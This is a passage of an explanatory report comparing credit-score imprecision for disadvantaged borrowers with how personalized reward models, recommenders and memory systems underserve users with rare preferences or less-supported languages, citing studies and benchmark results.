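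The rest of the gap arose mostly among people with no default on file, so the score was worse at predicting a disadvantaged borrower's first default. Adding records of payday loans, which the main bureaus often lack, did not improve the predictions. Blattner and Nelson suspect that unstable incomes are the cause. A person whose pay varies from month to month can have a spotless record until the month the money runs out, and more past records may not help predict that month. Blattner and Nelson could not rule out that other data, such as bank-account cash flow, would help.

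### What equally precise scores would change

A difference in AUC does not show how many people lose a loan. To estimate this, Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender who sees a credit score $s_1$ and a second signal $s_2$ that stands for everything else, such as home equity or a loan officer's impressions. The lender's estimate of an applicant is

$$\frac{h_1 s_1 + h_2 s_2 + h_0 m}{h_1 + h_2 + h_0}$$

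where $m$ is the average for the applicant's group, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the precision of the signals (one divided by the variance of their noise), and $h_0$ is one divided by the variance of true risk within the group. The small example above is the same calculation with one signal.

To measure how much lenders know about applicants' risk, Blattner and Nelson needed the default rate of applicants who only just get approved. If lenders knew nothing, these borderline borrowers would default as often as the average approved borrower. The more lenders know, the more the borderline default rate exceeds the average. This group can be observed because of a US law, the Community Reinvestment Act, under which regulators regularly examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans there shortly before an exam. If a bank makes ten extra loans for this reason and has three extra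 defaults, the borderline default rate is 30%.

In the actual data, 6.9% of borderline minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of borderline non-minority borrowers. Lenders who disliked minority applicants would have approved them only at lower risk, so these figures show no sign of prejudice. But the estimated noise in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, slightly more than the ratio between files with one entry and files with four in the example.

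Blattner and Nelson then simulated a market in which minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's, leaving their actual default risk unchanged. Lenders had approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. Equal precision raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer refusals of people who would have qualified if the lender had known their true risk. Equal precision also cut the disparity in misallocation, which includes both these mistaken refusals and loans to people whose true risk was too high, by up to half.

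For low-income applicants, who also started at about 35%, equal precision raised the approval rate by only 0.8 percentage points, because better scores revealed more of the bad risks among them as well as the good ones. The paper's headline finding that equal precision removes about half of the disparities therefore does not apply to low-income approval rates. The low-income estimates are also less certain, because the effect of bank exams on lending to this group was harder to measure. Both sets of results come from refinancing loans and assume perfect competition among lenders, and the model leaves out changes in interest rates.

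In another simulation, lenders saw only the credit score. This mainly widened the gap in mistaken refusals, which means the other information lenders gather was already helping some good borrowers with poor files get loans.

### How many people have no usable record

Mortgage applicants usually have some credit history, but other people have no file at all. Immigrants, for example, generally arrive with an empty US file, whatever their record abroad. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, estimated that 25.9 million adults had been credit invisible in 2010, meaning that they had no record at a nationwide bureau. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, cut that figure to 13.5 million:

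| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record too old to score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Record with too little information to score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Scored record | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The CFPB calculates the number of invisible adults by subtracting the number of credit records from the number of adults in the census. Its original data lacked records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so people with such records were counted as invisible. American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* reports that one of the major bureaus had left these records out of the data it supplied. The 2015 report also made a smaller mistake in the opposite direction by counting files as credit records even if they contained only inquiries,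 which are logged when a lender looks someone up. Correcting this alone would have raised the invisible share to 12.0%.

The correction barely changed the estimated share of adults without a score in 2010, lowering it from 19.3% to 18.4%. On net, it moved about 12 million people from the invisible group to the group whose records were too old or too thin to score. By 2020, about 7 million adults were invisible and about 25 million had a record that the model could not score.

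The corrected figure may be too low. It comes from subtracting the number of credit files from the number of residents, but some files belong to people who have left the country, so the subtraction undercounts residents without a file. Bakker and colleagues avoided this problem by matching individuals in census data to their credit files. They found a file for 91% of people by age 30, leaving 9% without one. Among 30-year-olds who appeared in the 2010 census, 96% had a file.

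### Low scores and imprecise scores

Bakker and colleagues also challenge the idea that thin files are the main reason for unequal access to credit. They linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people, using self-reported race from the census. At age 30, Black Americans were about as likely as others to have a credit file and had 10 accounts on average, compared with 11 for White Americans. Yet across all ages in 2020, the average credit score was 621 for Black Americans and 719 for White Americans.

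To find the source of this gap, the team reweighted the Black sample to match the White sample in one respect after another. Matching people on whether they had been added to someone else's credit card, often a parent's, explained 12% of the gap. The age and type of a person's first account explained almost nothing more. Late payments explained a further 65%. By age 30, 73% of Black Americans had fallen at least 90 days behind on some account or bill in the previous four years, compared with 36% of White Americans. The most common cause was a household bill, such as phone or electricity.

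This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's findings, because a score can be both low and precise. Their simulation equalized only the precision of scores, and about half of the approval gap remained. Differences in actual default risk, which Bakker and colleagues measure more directly, help explain the rest.

Even if late payments explain most of the gap in scores, the scores might still exaggerate the difference in risk. Bakker and colleagues tested this in two ways, with seemingly contradictory results. One test was for calibration, which means that people with the same score default equally often, whatever their group. Among people with a score of 650 in 2016, 61% of Black Americans and 47% of White Americans fell at least 90 days behind in the next four years. The figure was 54% for people whose parents were in the poorest fifth and 43% for those with parents in the richest fifth.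 By this test, scores understate the differences in risk between groups. VantageScore's researchers had found no such problem, but they had estimated race from ZIP codes. When Bakker and colleagues did the same, the difference largely disappeared.

The other test was for balance, which holds if people who go on to repay have the same average score in every group, and so do people who go on to default. Among people who had no 90-day delinquency from 2016 to 2020, Black Americans had started with scores 75 points lower than White Americans, and people from the poorest fifth of families with scores 41 points lower than people from the richest fifth. By this test, scores penalize reliable borrowers from disadvantaged groups.

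A small example shows why a score usually cannot pass both tests. Suppose a score has only two values, and that 10% of people labeled low-risk and 60% of people labeled high-risk default, in both groups. The score is then perfectly calibrated:

| Out of 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled low-risk | 80 | 40 |
| Labeled high-risk | 20 | 60 |
| Repay | 80 | 60 |
| Repay despite a high-risk label | 8 | 24 |

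Among people who repaid, 10% in group A and 40% in group B had a high-risk label. The lender can't tell in advance which high-risk people will repay, so to bring group B down to 10%, it would have to move 45 of them to the low-risk label. Group B would then have 85 people labeled low-risk, of whom 36% would default, compared with 10% of those labeled low-risk in group A, so the labels would no longer be calibrated. Labels can be calibrated and also mark the same share of repayers in each group as high-risk only if the groups default equally often or the score predicts perfectly.

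Real credit scores are neither calibrated nor balanced across racial groups, and fixing one problem would worsen the other. Bakker and colleagues estimate that adding the predictive information in race would widen the gap between Black and White Americans' scores from 100 points to about 130. This would improve calibration but lower the scores of Black borrowers, including those who repay. Raising Black borrowers' scores to achieve balance would make the scores understate their risk even more. In the 2025 Census Bureau version of *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker and colleagues conclude that fixing both problems requires reducing the racial differences in late payment.

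Noise alone can make credit scores poorly calibrated. Some people have a score of 650 only because they have been lucky so far. They are riskier than others with that score, and they are more common in a group whose average risk is higher. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, scores with noise but no built-in bias were miscalibrated in the same way whenever the groups' underlying risks differed. If noise is the cause, the miscalibration should be worst when files are short, and Bakker and colleagues find that it is. Black 25-year-olds were 23% more likely to fall behind on payments than White 25-year-olds with the same score. The gap shrank by age 30 but never closed, so a longer record corrects only part of the error.

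### How refusal keeps a file thin

In the earlier example, the applicant with one entry had an estimate of 60 and needed 62. A second entry of 70 would have raised the estimate to $(2 \times 70 + 50)/3 = 63.3$, enough for approval. But the applicant needs a loan to earn that entry, and the lender has just refused one. An equally reliable applicant who starts with four entries gets the loan, repays it and then has five.

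Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis, after the theory that past unemployment can keep future unemployment high. Unequal access to credit leads to unequal records, which lead to unequal access again. For example, scores are more precise for people whose files include a mortgage, but people whom lenders refuse do not get one. A refused applicant's file can still get worse, because debt collectors report unpaid phone and electricity bills even if the person has no loans.

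The evidence for this cycle is mostly indirect. Bakker and colleagues sorted people in their twenties into five groups by their 2008 credit scores. The gap between the second and fourth groups was 134 points in 2008 and 122 points in 2020. Refusals could explain why the gap lasted, but so could lasting differences in income or habits. Black and White Americans have a similar number of accounts at age 30, which suggests that refusal does not keep most files thin, although an average can hide a minority who never get started with credit.

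### Where the comparison with assistants fails

A lender that is unsure about an applicant refuses the loan, but a new user of an assistant still gets a generic answer, which is often a good one if the user is typical. Being typical doesn't protect a loan applicant in the same way. In the example above, the average applicant was 12 points below the cutoff, and a fuller file would only have confirmed that.

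A user who gets a generic answer can also add to their record, for example by replying that the answer was too technical. A refused borrower gets no such chance to show that they would repay. The assistant can usually believe what the user says, because a user gains nothing by asking for plain language when they want jargon. A lender cannot rely on an applicant's promise to repay, since unreliable applicants would promise the same. The closest parallel to a refused loan is a newcomer who finds the first answers useless and leaves.

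The causes of poor service may also differ between lending and assistants. Separate scoring models gave minority borrowers almost no benefit, because similar facts predict default in every group. When an assistant serves atypical users poorly, the model itself can be the cause.

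## Why personalized models learn common preferences better than rare ones

A personalized reward model can give every user different scores, so its design allows it to learn what an atypical user wants. But training adjusts the model to reduce its total error on all users' choices, and choices that reflect common preferences account for most of that total.

### How a shared loss favors the majority

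Suppose 100 users compare the simple and the technical answer about back pain, and 90 choose the simple one. Each choice adds $-\log p$ to the total error, or loss, where $p$ is the probability the Bradley–Terry model gives to the chosen answer. The choice pushes on the difference between the two scores with a strength of $1-p$, which is the size of this term's slope. A choice the model predicts at 90% therefore pushes with a strength of 0.1, while one it predicts at 10% pushes with a strength of 0.9.

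A model without personalization has only one number to adjust here, the simple answer's lead $s$. At first $s = 0$ and each answer has a 50% chance, so the 90 users push the lead up with a total strength of 45 and the other ten push it down with 5. The lead grows until the simple answer has a 90% chance, where the two sides balance at 9 each. The model then picks the simple answer for everyone and is wrong about all ten users who want the technical one.

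Now add a second number, $c$, which the model subtracts from the lead for users whose records show that they want technical answers. This model can represent both preferences. With $s = 3$ and $c = 6$, it would give every user's choice a 95% probability. But all 100 users push on $s$ and only ten push on $c$, so the first training step changes $s$ eight times as much as $c$. If each step moves both numbers by the average push per user, the model's probabilities for the users' actual choices change like this:

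| Training steps | Majority's choice | Minority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 85% | 26% |
| 40 | 93% | 51% |
| 100 | 96% | 78% |

The model learns the common preference first and applies it to everyone, so the early training steps make predictions worse for the minority. Undoing this takes about 40 steps. The average rises from 50% to 79% in the first ten steps, so a developer who watches only the average may stop training before predictions for the minority recover.

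Real training makes $c$ harder to learn in two more ways. Developers usually update a model on small batches of examples. If each batch holds the choices of ten random users, 35% of batches contain nobody from the minority, so the updates to $c$ are irregular as well as weak. The model must also work out from each record who wants technical answers, which is not necessary for learning $s$. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) trace the failures of personalized reward models to common preferences producing more frequent and more consistent training signals than rare ones.

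### Niche tastes in recommender systems

Recommender systems had this problem before language models did. Collaborative filtering, a standard method, predicts what someone will like from people with similar records. It works badly for "grey sheep", people whose tastes match no large group. Researchers call the resulting gap in quality mainstream bias. *Leave No User Behind* (2021) cites evidence that listeners outside the mainstream are likely to get the worst music recommendations.

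Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured this gap among users of a film site, Yelp and Amazon in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*. They scored how mainstream each user was by the average overlap between that user's record and everyone else's, then split users into five equal groups. They measured recommendation quality with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items the user chose appear near the top of a list of 20. On the film data, an ordinary model scored 0.235 for the least mainstream fifth and 0.455 for the most mainstream.

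The model also learned the two groups' preferences at different speeds. Quality for the most mainstream users peaked after about 60 passes through the data, while quality for the least mainstream peaked after nearly 300, so no single stopping point suits both. A second cause, according to Pan and colleagues, is that data from people with other tastes can make predictions for a niche user worse.

Their remedy, TALL, trains 100 small models and mixes them for each person according to how well each one predicts that person's choices. It also shifts training weight towards people whose predictions are still improving. Quality rose for every group:

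| Data | Least mainstream, before → after | Most mainstream, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.235 → 0.275 | 0.455 → 0.473 |
| Yelp | 0.069 → 0.077 | 0.136 → 0.151 |
| Amazon CDs and vinyl | 0.110 → 0.139 | 0.160 → 0.201 |

The difference between the groups narrowed on the film data but widened on the other two.

Part of the gap probably reflects short histories, since a person with few recorded choices has little overlap with other users. The thesis *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that non-mainstream users tend to be less active and have less informative records. It found that identifying niche users by how badly the system served them worked better, and that giving errors on those users more weight in training then made quality more even across users.

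Longer training cannot help if the model lacks the capacity to represent the rare preference. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves this for a recommender that keeps only the strongest patterns in its ratings. If the majority likes popular items, the minority likes niche ones, and the recommender keeps the majority's patterns but drops the minority's, then under honest ratings every majority user gets their favorite item, while minority users get popular items they do not like. Minority users could get items they like if majority users deliberately rated niche items higher, and the paper gives conditions under which this would leave nobody worse off.

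### Rare preferences in personalized reward models

Zhao, Ni and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language-model personalization, using simulated users. For their version of the Personal-LLM benchmark, they created 100 users, each with a different weighting of ten existing reward models. They drew the weights so unevenly that nearly all of a user's weight fell on one reward model. For every question, the user's favorite among eight answers was the one with the highest weighted score, and the model being tested had to tell it from the lowest-scoring one. The team then checked how often other users would have made the same choices, and called the 15 users with the least agreement the minority.

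The other benchmark, DSP, has 500 simulated users who each prefer one style of answer. An academic style is the favorite of 60% of them, a business style of 25%, and three minority styles of 5% each. In both benchmarks, every user supplied 20 choices for training.

Three of the methods personalize without any special protection for minorities. VPL compresses a user's past choices into a few hidden traits. GPO trains a separate small network to predict new choices from a handful of examples. P-RLHF learns a vector for each user, built from components that all users share. The percentages of choices that each method predicted correctly were:

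| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Extra weight on minority | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |
| Minority specialist | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |

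GPO was right only 34% of the time for the Personal-LLM minority, compared with 50% for random guessing, so it usually predicted the opposite of what these users wanted. Both VPL and GPO were less accurate for them than the model with no personalization. P-RLHF helped a great deal but still left a gap of 19 points.

The last row of the table suggests that rare preferences are not simply harder to predict. The minority specialist is the P-RLHF model after further training on minority users' choices alone. It predicted 86.67% of their choices correctly, almost matching P-RLHF's accuracy for the majority. The same model can learn rare preferences once common ones no longer dominate its training, but it then loses much of its accuracy for majority users.

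Pareto Fairness Optimization (PAFO) aims to combine the abilities of a majority specialist and a minority specialist in one model. It first trains a model on all users, which serves as the majority specialist, and then adapts that model into a minority specialist. A copy of the minority specialist becomes the final model and is trained on all users again with two targets. These are the user's actual choice and the probability that the specialist for that user's group assigns to it, which also reflects how strongly the group prefers one answer. This step, called distillation, lets the shared model learn the minority specialist's preferences from minority users' examples.

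In one DSP example, the question is what a person needs for a successful job hunt, and the simulated user likes literature and prefers a rhyming answer. P-RLHF scored the rhyming answer 3.77 points below a conventional list, implying a 2% chance that the user would choose it. PAFO scored it 0.66 points above the list, implying a 66% chance.

PAFO raised minority accuracy over P-RLHF on both benchmarks without lowering majority accuracy, but it closed only 29% of the gap to the minority specialist on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP. Its advantage over giving minority examples more weight is uncertain. On Personal-LLM, PAFO scored 75.00% and extra weighting scored 73.33%, a difference of five of the test's 300 minority choices. The researchers also tried only weights of 1.1 to 1.3, whereas a group with 15% of the data would need a weight of about 5.7 to count as much as the rest. On DSP, extra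 weighting lowered majority accuracy by two points compared with P-RLHF, and PAFO avoided that loss.

Training requires information about which group each user belongs to, although the finished model does not. This information is easy to get in the simulation because the ten scorers can rate any answer, which makes it possible to check whether two users would agree. Real users rarely judge the same pair of answers, so a company would have to guess who is in the minority.

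### A separate model for every user

The most direct protection is to train a user's model without other people's choices. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this and seven other methods on three datasets. One contains the choices of five real people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. The other two are synthetic, and one is a different version of Personal-LLM in which eight reward models each simulate one user.

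Dong and colleagues call someone a minority user if a majority vote among all users predicts that person's choices less than half the time. None of the five real people qualified, since the vote matched each of them at least 81% of the time. Only one simulated user did, at 33%. The table compares this user with the average of the other seven:

| Method | Minority user | Other seven users |
|---|---|---|
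| One shared model, no personalization | 35% | 77% |
| VPL | 35% | 77% |
| Separate model for each user | 71% | 82% |
| Shared model with a vector for each user | 57% | 88% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |

Separate models doubled the minority user's accuracy because only that user's choices shaped the model. The shared model with user vectors, which is built like P-RLHF, raised it less because its other weights still had to fit the other seven users. Those seven resembled one another, so they benefited from pooling and scored six points higher than with separate models.

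Separate models need many choices to reach their best results. Their average accuracy on Personal-LLM rose from 74% with 1,000 training examples to 86% with 100,000. Separate models also offer little benefit to people who mostly agree. On the real people's choices, they reached 62% with the most data available, compared with 64% for one shared model and 68% for the shared model with user vectors.

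New users cannot supply thousands of choices, so Dong and colleagues also tested methods on new Personal-LLM users with only 30, 100 or 300 pairs of answers. GPO predicted 83% of their choices correctly after 30 pairs and 85% after 100, which equaled separate models trained on full datasets. The unpersonalized model scored 74%. Using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%, and training the shared model further on the new user's pairs gave 71% to 73%, slightly worse than the unpersonalized model. GPO did well because it is trained to infer preferences from a few examples. These figures are averages, so results could differ for a new user with rare preferences.

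The same study found a cost in safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that could reliably score safe and well-reasoned answers above bad ones, trained it on users' preferences and tested it again. They report losses of up to 20%. But their averages suggest that personalization itself was not the main cause:

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on preferences | 92% | 84% |
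| Separate models, Personal-LLM | 88% | 83% |
| One shared model, Personal-LLM | 83% | 75% |
| Separate models, P-SOUPS | 82% | 77% |
| One shared model, P-SOUPS | 70% | 58% |

The users in P-SOUPS, the other synthetic dataset, have deliberately opposite preferences. The shared model lost more than the separate models on both synthetic datasets, and it lost most where users disagreed most. Training a model on contradictory choices may damage it more than fitting it to one person does. On the real people's choices, the separate models lost nothing in either respect.

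### Opposite results for GPO

GPO was the worst method for the minority in Zhao and colleagues' version of Personal-LLM and the best in Dong and colleagues' version. The most likely reason is the amount of training data. GPO has to learn how choices reveal preferences in general, and the 100 users in Zhao and colleagues' PAFO experiment supplied only 2,000 training choices in total. Dong and colleagues trained on up to 100,000 examples, and GPO's average accuracy rose from 72% to 81% as the data increased. Their minority user also supplied an eighth of the data and had one consistent preference, whereas Zhao and colleagues' 15 minority users could differ from each other as well as from the majority. Neither team tested these explanations.

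GPO performed inconsistently even in Dong and colleagues' experiments. Its accuracy was below chance for two of the seven majority users and never exceeded 51% on P-SOUPS. A company should not rely on it to protect minority users just because it served one simulated user well.

VPL did not help the minority in either study. In Dong and colleagues' test, its accuracy matched the unpersonalized model's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users, which suggests that it learned to make the same predictions regardless of who the user was.

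### Comparing each answer with the right baseline

Rare preferences can lose out again when developers use the scores to train the assistant itself. In a common method, GRPO, the assistant writes several answers to one request, and a reward $R$ scores each. Training then encourages answers that beat the batch average and discourages the rest. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, replace the batch average with a running average for users with similar preferences. In their method, P-GRPO, the strength of the encouragement is

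$$\frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

where $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all past rewards for preference group $p$.

The difference between GRPO and P-GRPO matters most for preferences that the assistant seldom satisfies. Suppose each answer either passes or fails, only 10% pass for one group, and the assistant writes four answers per batch. All four fail in 66% of batches. Each score then equals the batch average, so the assistant learns nothing from the batch under GRPO. If half of all answers passed, only 12.5% of batches would have four equal scores. For the group with the 10% pass rate, P-GRPO compares each score with the group's past average of 0.1, so it slightly discourages each answer when all four fail. If one of the four passes, P-GRPO encourages it with a strength of 3, compared with about 1.7 under GRPO.

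The benefit of P-GRPO comes from small batches, whose averages are unreliable. Wang and colleagues' worked example, with pass rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, does not show this. It puts the true pass rates into the GRPO formula, which gives the strongest average push at 50%, but the P-GRPO formula gives exactly the same result when the averages are the same.

On a film-choice task with real viewing histories, P-GRPO raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 12.5 points to 11.3. VPL reached 75.3%, but its gap was 23.2 points. The groups were based on age, gender and occupation, so this result does not directly show how well either method serves people with rare tastes.

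P-GRPO also depends on correct group labels. With 75% of the labels replaced by random ones, accuracy was 73.9%, still higher than under GRPO, but the gap grew to 18.7 points. Splitting users into 50 groups instead of ten widened the gap to 26.9 points, probably because some groups became too small for reliable averages. Poor labels can therefore hurt the worst-served group even when average accuracy is higher than under GRPO.

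The model that training starts from can introduce further bias. Developers usually penalize an assistant for drifting too far from this reference model. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the reference model tends to overfit majority behavior, so the penalty can pull answers for minority users towards what the majority likes. It proposes a separate reference model for each group, which again requires sorting users into groups.

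### Which preferences the data can reveal

All these remedies assume that users' choices contain enough information about the rare preference. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies when this is true for reward models that score answers on a shared set of qualities and weight those scores differently for each user. If the qualities are clinical detail and plainness, and every user weights them equally, the users' choices reveal only the sum of an answer's two scores, so the model cannot learn how much of each quality the answer has. If one user weights detail at 0.8 and plainness at 0.2, and another does the reverse, the model can use their combined choices to learn the two scores separately.

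Kang's diversity condition generalizes this. It requires users' weights to together cover every direction that could change which answer is best for someone. The theorem concerns regret, the total amount by which the system's recommendations fall short of each user's best answer. A simple learner's regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs if the condition holds, but if it fails, regret for any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions.

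The theorem makes the strong assumption that each user's best answer scores higher than the second-best by some minimum margin. If two candidate models give nearly the same scores, this margin already ensures that they recommend the same answers, so it is unclear whether the diversity condition can ever fail while the assumption holds. The positive half of the theorem is more useful, and Kang supports it with simulations of 10 to 100 users.

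Even one user in a thousand can be enough to cover a preference direction, but as such users become rarer, the evidence weakens and the upper bound on regret rises. Kang also assumes that the learner finds the best possible fit to its data at every step. A real training run that stops early can miss a preference that the best fit would have captured.

### From simulated minorities to real ones

Evidence from real people supports the direction of these findings. Niche users got worse recommendations on all three of Pan and colleagues' datasets. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research on annotators, the people who judge answers for training. Language models mispredicted the preferences of minority annotators even when they captured the majority's well. The paper adds that mismatches can accumulate, since one person may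 differ from the majority in the formality, detail and style they want.

The size of the gap is much less certain. The simulated minority users are extreme. The one in Dong and colleagues' study disagreed with the majority vote on two thirds of all choices, while the five real people disagreed on less than a fifth. That would make the simulated gap too large. But simulated users never contradict themselves, whereas the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often did. Twenty choices by a real atypical user would therefore contain less information than twenty by a simulated one, which could make a real gap harder to close.

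The largest test with real people found little benefit from individual data. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four assistants without knowing which was which: a generic model, one that read a description of the person in its prompt, one trained on everyone's ratings together, and one that had learned a vector from that person's own ratings, as in P-RLHF. People preferred the two models trained on ratings to the other two, but the individual vectors added only a marginal gain over the pooled ratings. The average gain could be small even if a few atypical people benefited a lot. It could also be small because two-year-old ratings are a poor guide to what someone wants now.

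Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each of the 530 participants. The simulated users ranked the four assistants in much the same order as the real ones, but they predicted each person's judgments far less well than that person's own repeated judgments did. They were also much more alike than the real participants. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators and likewise found that they behaved very differently from real users on coding and writing tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users are more polite and ask more questions than real ones, and that tests with them obscure differences in how well AI agents serve different demographic groups.

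Personal-LLM uses reward models to stand in for users, which produces minorities with unrealistically sharp preferences. Having language models role-play users instead produces too few unusual people, so a company that tests its assistant only on these simulated users could find no quality gap even if its atypical customers face a large one.

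## Users who write in less-supported languages

A user's language can make them atypical for an assistant even if their needs are common. Suppose a nurse in Tanzania asks an assistant in Swahili for help with planning shifts. She may get a worse answer than a nurse in Ireland for three reasons. The model may be weaker in Swahili. The memory software may store fewer facts about her or fail to retrieve them when she asks. The population prior, which fills in missing information about her, may be based mostly on people who write in English.

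Only the memory software and the prior are part of personalization. A weak model widens the quality gap whether memory is on or off, while poor memory search reduces how much a user gains from personalization, however long she uses the assistant. The two problems can overlap, since the weaker models in most of Su and colleagues' tests also benefited less from a user's history.

### Weaker answers with or without memory

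*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that an automatic grader consistently scored answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew below answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To test whether the grader was biased toward some languages, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, which suggests that the Hindi answers really were worse.

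However, English is not always a model's best language. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compared three models with human readers in 12 languages, and none of the models did best in English. Only GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian came close to human accuracy. All three models scored low in Greek and Japanese, which the paper attributes to the languages' scripts combined with limited training data.

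Those are older models answering short questions. Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *BABELARENA*, gave newer ones longer jobs, such as ordering food, planning a trip or handling a customer's request. They translated 699 tasks into 23 languages and sorted the languages by how much training data exists for them. The high-resource group includes English, Chinese and Arabic, and the low-resource group includes Khmer, Kazakh and Tamil. The models completed these percentages of tasks in a single attempt:

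| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 43.9 | 36.8 |

Every model lost between 5.7 and 9.5 points from the high-resource group to the low-resource one. The models also slipped out of the user's language more often in the low-resource group, usually into English. Some of the loss may come from the test itself, because the translations into low-resource languages scored 3.91 out of 5 for quality and those into high-resource languages 4.28. (Human experts gave the scores for the high-resource languages and a language model gave the rest, so even this comparison is rough.)

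None of these tests gave the model a record of the user, so they measure the disadvantage a Swahili speaker faces before memory has any effect.

### Finding the right memory

Most memory systems turn every stored passage into a vector, do the same with each new question, and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. This works across languages only if the system gives a Swahili sentence and its English translation similar vectors. People who discuss work in English and family in Swahili depend on this, as does anyone who writes in another language to an assistant that takes notes in English.

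Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, measured how much gets lost. Their AI agents answered hard English questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The team translated the documents that contained the evidence and left the questions in English. The table gives results in percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, with the best of the search programs they tried:

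| Language of the evidence | Evidence found | Correct answers after searching | Correct answers with evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.20 | 42.86 | 92.86 |
| Seven other high-resource languages | 28.48 | 18.39 | 89.67 |
| Four low-resource African languages | 18.00 | 10.87 | 87.32 |

When the agent had to search, its accuracy was 7.5 points lower with evidence in low-resource languages than with evidence in high-resource ones. When the team gave it the evidence, the gap shrank to just over two points, which could be due to chance given the number of questions. The model can mostly read Wolof and Yoruba once it has the right page, but it seldom finds that page.

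The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. The agent found 23.7% of the evidence in Swahili but only 17.7% in Korean and 12.3% in Japanese. However, the team ran the test only once, and each language had its own set of about 69 questions, so some sets may have been harder.

Searching more helps, but a smaller agent, GPT-OSS-20B, needed about 29 searches per question to get 15.2% of answers right on the translated documents, compared with about two on the English documents. Larger models show signs of the same problem in Kuang and colleagues' tasks. In low-resource languages, shopping tasks took 1.31 to 1.80 times as many tool calls as in English, while the food, travel and local-service tasks took 0.93 to 1.13 times as many. Kuang and colleagues suspect that the agents had to repeat product catalog searches because their first queries failed.

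A better model may not make up for poor memory search. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested memory software on the simulated daily conversations of 50 people. Switching memory programs raised accuracy by more than 21 points on two measures, while moving from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter one raised it by at most 4.4 points.

Lu and colleagues' test is harsher than ordinary use of memory in two ways. The agent searched a large document collection, and except in the English comparison, the evidence was in a different language from the question. Most people's histories are much smaller and mostly in one language. Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues (2026), in *RUMBA*, came closer to that situation. Contributors wrote 85 long conversations with a Russian assistant and 1,543 questions about them, and the team produced an English version by machine translation with human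 checks. Some systems searched a memory of the conversations, while others received the whole history in the prompt. They answered these percentages of questions correctly:

| System | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|
| mem0 (memory search) | 53.2 | 54.1 |
| memOS (memory search) | 66.8 | 70.0 |
| cortex (memory search) | 68.2 | 55.8 |
| Simple retrieval | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole history | 78.6 | 82.0 |
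| GPT-5.4, whole history | 83.6 | 84.0 |

Russian speakers do not face a consistent penalty in this comparison. But different automatic judges graded Russian and English, so gaps of a few points mean little. The Russian test also used a search model built for Russian in the systems that allowed it. Russian has plenty of training text and specialist tools, much more than Swahili has, so these results are probably close to the best case for a language other than English.

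Kim (2026), in *Wontopos Tablet 2*, gives results for a wider range of languages. This is the vendor's own test of a commercial memory service, and it involves photographs instead of text. The service stored 300 photographs without captions. Native speakers of 14 languages had described each one, and the service had to find the photograph from the description. The right photograph appeared among the first five results this often:

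| Language | Service | Open multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 100% | 88% |
| English | 97% | 86% |
| Hindi | 86% | 49% |
| Telugu | 64% | 5% |
| Swahili | 53% | 6% |

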